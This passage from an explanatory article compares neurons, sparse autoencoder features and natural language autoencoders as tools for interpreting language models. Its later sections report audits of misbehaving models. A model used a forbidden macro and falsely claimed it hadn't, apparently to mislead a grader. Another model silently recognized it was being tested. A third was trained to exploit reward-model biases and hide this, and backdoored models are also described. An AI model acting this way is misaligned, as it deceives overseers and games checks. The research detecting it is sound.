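| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with single neurons being readable, since 286,000 neurons could each have one job. But even then, a large model wouldn't be easy to explain, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one predicted token. Circuits for a narrow task can be much smaller, like the agreement circuits of about 200 neurons, because they only have to account for one difference in the output.

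Part of the increase may come from the fixed limit of 2.9%. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise: 0.058 at a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 at a loss of 3.0. The larger model therefore has to preserve its predictions more exactly.

The study also corrects the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. They left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the limit. The model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

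Routing may make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to any word ending in "s", but the router sends its expert only legal text. Its strongest examples would all come from legal text, so an observer might think it detects law. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. The researchers then grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

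The narrow label would still predict what the neuron does in practice, because the router is part of the model. But it would attribute to the neuron a selectivity that comes from the router. It is unclear whether this problem affects the results of Tigges and colleagues. The researchers haven't repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The problem doesn't affect Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, because that model is dense and has no router.

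### Dependence on the text

Any description of a neuron also depends on the text in which researchers observe it. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change from one dataset to another. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this matters especially for safety, where researchers want to anticipate behaviour not yet seen. It suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes that, at minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

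This objection also applies to learned features, since SAEs train on a particular collection of text. Neurons have one advantage, which is that if a neuron does something unexpected on unusual text, researchers can correct its description without changing the neuron. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no feature for the unexpected behaviour, in which case researchers have to train a new dictionary.

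Several established researchers think Cammarata's essay changes little. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

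Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognizable job, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. Accurate labels for individual neurons don't explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that the essay offers no full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

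### Who counts the jobs?

The estimate of 1.7% and the estimate of 90% are not two readings on one scale. The main studies count different things:

| Study | What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project | Neurons whose activations a short description predicts well | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Types of computation that a neuron takes part in | Most neurons have one, or one that dominates |
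| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The number of jobs a neuron has also depends on how finely someone divides them. Cammarata gives the example of related idioms in two languages, which one auditor might count as one job and another as two. Someone who sorts by topic would count two jobs for the "John" neuron, while someone who sorts by output would count one. Someone who knows how the "do it yourself" neuron developed would count one job for it, but someone who sees only the finished model would count at least two.

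Researchers could avoid this problem by limiting every description to the same length and measuring how well it predicts the neuron's activity and effects on new text. A neuron with several loosely related functions would then score lower than one with a single function, and nobody would have to decide where one function ends and the next begins. Tigges and colleagues' simulation test comes close to this. Their detection test would come closer if it replaced random text with text that nearly fits the description, much as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared events matched on other properties.

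### The standard for learned features

Neurons are now tested in a way that is easier in one respect than the 2023 comparison that made the case for learned features. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported a median neuron score of 0 out of 14, took its examples from the whole range of activation. The 2026 work concentrates on the strongest activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron look as if it had one meaning. Tigges and colleagues can defend this choice with their removal experiment, which shows that weak activations matter much less to the model's predictions. But comparing their results with the 2023 scores means comparing different parts of the activation range as well as different models.

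Researchers don't hold learned features to a perfect standard either. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao proposed judging SAEs partly by whether someone can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when their features activate. An explanation is necessary if it fits every input that activates the feature, and sufficient if every input that fits it activates the feature. The Arabic feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* fails the first condition, because only 81% of the tokens that activated it were in Arabic script. The feature for words starting with "s" fails the second, because "short" didn't activate it. Applying these conditions strictly would mean rejecting both features, even though researchers present the Arabic one as a success.

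A 2.9% rise in loss also needs careful interpretation, because Bushnaq's argument about lost compute applies to neurons too. In the earlier example, the last tenfold increase in training compute lowered a model's loss from 2.2 to 2.0. A 2.9% rise from 2.0 would cancel the benefit of about half the compute. The SAE for GPT-4 cancelled the benefit of 90%, although it replaced activations at only one place, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed neuron activations in every layer. This seems to favour neurons, but the SAE had to reconstruct everything at that place, while the removal experiment left the residual stream, the attention layers and the shared expert intact.

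A fair comparison of neurons and learned features would use the same model, text and range of activations for both, with descriptions of equal length and judges who don't know which is which. It would also include units from a network with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found that features from such networks can get good description scores. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of neurons to test Cammarata's 90% claim.

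## Do learned features do practical work that other tools cannot?

Testing features on practical tasks depends less on how someone words or judges a feature's description. For example, researchers can try to use features to detect harmful requests or to make a model write about a chosen subject. If learned features match the variables that a network computes with, they should work better for these tasks than arbitrary directions in the same activations. They might also work better than standard tools that are not designed to find the network's parts.

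Learned features should have the largest advantage when labelled examples are scarce. Suppose one of a dictionary's 131,072 features is active exactly when a text has some property, and each of the others matches the property on half of all texts by chance. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong features. After 17 examples about one wrong feature is left, and after 20 the chance that any is left is about one in eight. A linear probe on the raw activations has thousands of weights, and many settings of those weights would fit 20 examples perfectly but fail on new text.

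Still, a poor result on such a task doesn't show that the features are wrong. The labels define a concept that people care about, but the network may not use that concept. An SAE also discards part of the activation, which a probe on the raw activations can still use. A good result doesn't show that the features are right, either. Subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another can give a good steering vector, even though the vector depends on which texts the researcher chose. Korznikov and colleagues also got respectable probing scores from dictionaries with parts frozen at random values.

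### Learned features as classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe). The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one statement follows from another, and mainly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

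They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each task, they chose the best method on validation examples and scored it on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding an option can lower the test score. If the SAE probe beats logistic regression by 0.91 to 0.90 on the validation examples but loses by 0.87 to 0.89 on the test examples, including it lowers the score by 0.02.

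With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, so they then tested conditions where features should have helped more. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The small-sample result is the most damaging because it contradicts the argument from scarce data. Either few of these concepts had a feature that matched them well, or ordinary probes overfit less than the argument assumes.

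In eight further datasets, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and logistic regression often generalized better there too. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active in several languages, but this one evidently tracked an English expression, and its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this.

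Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Switching to the earlier method on 60 of the datasets made SAE probes look much better, until the baselines could also use the whole text:

| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | Tasks on which the SAE probe wins |
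|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever does better in validation | Whichever does better in validation | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent gain therefore came from reading more tokens. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

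In the discussion of Kantamneni and Engels's *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, one commenter argues that even an ideal SAE, with every feature of the model and no reconstruction error, might lose this comparison. Someone replies that the results do matter little to people who only want to discover features, but that SAEs might still be less useful if they capture the model's own concepts and miss the ones people want. If the commenter is right, features could be the network's units despite losing this comparison, but the comparison could then no longer be used to test whether they are.

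### Harmful requests and a change of priorities

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied one task relevant to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Probes that used a few SAE features did worse, although using only a few meaningful features should have made them less likely to rely on accidental cues in the training data.

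The team deprioritized fundamental SAE research because of this and parallel work. A team member said in the comments on the post that the probing result was only one factor. The team member added that other attempts at practical tasks had failed, problems such as absorption had been found, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. By December 2025, the team had shifted further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly.

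Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, disagrees about what the probing experiment tested. He argues that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe on a few of its features might not generalize much better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. The team member replied that a large gap is still bad for SAEs because it suggests they failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs were poor.

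A dictionary with no feature for harmful intent is correct if the model has no single variable for it, but is missing something important if the model does. Human labels can't settle which of the two explanations is true. Another commenter suggests using features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. That would be a fairer test, since the model's behaviour depends on its own concepts rather than the labellers'.

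### Steering with a chosen concept

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to include it in its answers. A language model writes example responses to instructions, some with the concept and some without, and supervised methods learn from these examples. To steer with an SAE, the researcher looks for a feature whose label matches the concept, such as "cake", and increases its activation. Another language model judges the steered answers.

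SAEs weren't competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, while simple methods such as subtracting average activations worked best for detection. The steering result is weak evidence about whether features are a network's parts, because a prompt can use everything the model has learned about following instructions. The detection result is more relevant because a difference of averages is a single direction in activation space, like a feature's decoder vector, and took far less work to find.

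Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison underrated SAEs. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. When they used only the parts of the procedure based on interpretability, the chosen features still had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels. This agrees with the finding of Arad and colleagues that many features steer badly but a quick test can pick out better ones. At least some of the SAEs' low score on *AxBench* therefore came from poor labelling or selection of features, and the dictionary contained useful directions.

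However, supervised selection requires labelled examples, and one of the SAE's main attractions is that it doesn't need them. Searching a large dictionary with labels could also turn up a useful direction by luck. Applying the same search to neurons, or to a partly random dictionary, would show how often that happens. Jørgensen and Hansen also present evidence that successful steering may not need a very sparse dictionary, which fits poorly with the theory behind SAEs because that theory depends on sparsity.

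### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Every test so far starts with a concept that somebody has already named. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Someone who doesn't yet know what to label can't use a labelled dataset, but they can search a dictionary's thousands of candidates, each of which comes with examples. Researchers also use dictionaries to compare datasets or models by looking for features that are more active in one than in the other.

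The best-known discoveries came from attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and found that features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Most people would have expected a model that writes one token at a time to select the rhyme only at the end of the line.

Kantamneni and colleagues made more modest discoveries in their own datasets. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of these really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a punctuation feature did well at telling human text from ChatGPT text, because the ChatGPT texts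 more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier trained on this dataset would therefore have learned partly to check the last character.

Yet logistic regression could find both problems. It also flagged mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. In their account of the work, Kantamneni and Engels still call such tasks the best current case for SAEs. Features made the problems easier to notice because a public website already offered labels and examples for those features. A classifier also gives only one direction, which might hide a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to find such problems in a limited time.

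Marks sees more value in a related use, correcting a model when no data isolate the problem. His example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography and has learned to rely on gender. The sparse feature circuits project removed features whose labels concerned gender, without the labelled data separating gender from profession that an ordinary probe needs. But researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems, although he still thinks the argument for it is sound.

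The argument that features help researchers make discoveries is plausible, but it rests on examples for which simpler solutions have repeatedly been found. To show that features are better for forming hypotheses, researchers would have to count how many correct hypotheses people form with features and without them. Another participant in the DeepMind discussion similarly compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help people make sense of data without revealing its true structure.

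### Neurons chosen without training

A network's own neurons are a harder baseline for dictionaries to beat, because they need no extra training. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap followed their study of what neurons write with tests of whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with their output.

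The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The probing studies found roughly the same for SAE features. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. If that holds more widely, good steering is even weaker evidence that a dictionary has found something special, because neurons, which dictionaries were meant to replace, can also steer well.

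Neurons also make it easy to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which changes the weights but leaves every neuron in place. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden fault, such as a backdoor that triggers bad behaviour, and the comparison helped an auditor find the fault. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. An auditor using a dictionary would have to assume that features learned from the original model still describe the new one, or train another dictionary and match its features to those in the first.

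They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and neurons helped to show how. Ordinary test scores can't reveal this, since a model gets the question wrong whether the knowledge is hidden or gone. Studying these models is a better example of what looking inside a network can add than detecting harmful text, which a classifier can do.

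### Describing activations in words

SAEs and neurons both offer a fixed list of units. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, have no list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and has to produce the vector. Training makes this loss small on average:

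loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. This formula is the first term of the SAE's loss, with a text of up to about 500 tokens replacing the list of feature activations.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. After training, the NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Rewording the text or translating it into French lowered this figure only a little, so the two copies probably weren't exchanging a hidden code.

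Researchers can also use an NLA to steer a model. They edit the text, reconstruct a vector from each version, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description for the rabbit couplet, along with other words to match, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half of the time. In another test, the system prompt included a statement that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and steering with random vectors had less effect.

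Anthropic used NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the answer began, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written reasoning never mentioned.

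The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Checking 50 tokens gives many chances for a false alarm, but in ordinary use they flagged two of 50 coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss a lot, since on one evaluation it found less awareness than the model's written statements showed.

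One experiment compared NLAs with SAEs by having AI agents look for the root cause of a model's behavior. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause even without access to the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biases in reward models.

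The researchers had trained that SAE on general text without the invented documents. In earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data also included the documents. The SAE therefore failed because its training data lacked them, which would matter in a real audit, where nobody knows which documents to include. The NLA had an advantage, though, because its two halves started as copies of the target model. Its verbalizer may have recalled the documents from its own weights instead of reading them from the activation. That is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what one activation contains, though perhaps not for an auditor. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, they found the cause almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

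NLA descriptions also contain invented details. A description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Broad themes and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend checking important claims by other means. In one audit, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The learned features showed which earlier part of the computation the answer came from, which the NLA couldn't do.

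Features also take much less compute to apply than NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens of a transcript, while an SAE needs little more than a matrix multiplication per activation.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its aims, as DeepMind's did. Its main goal used to be to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), it now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey explains that models are solving more problems without visible reasoning and that recent incidents needed investigating. These are reasons to want results soon, not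 evidence against using features as units. Anthropic continued to work on dictionaries in 2026, and in June Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE.
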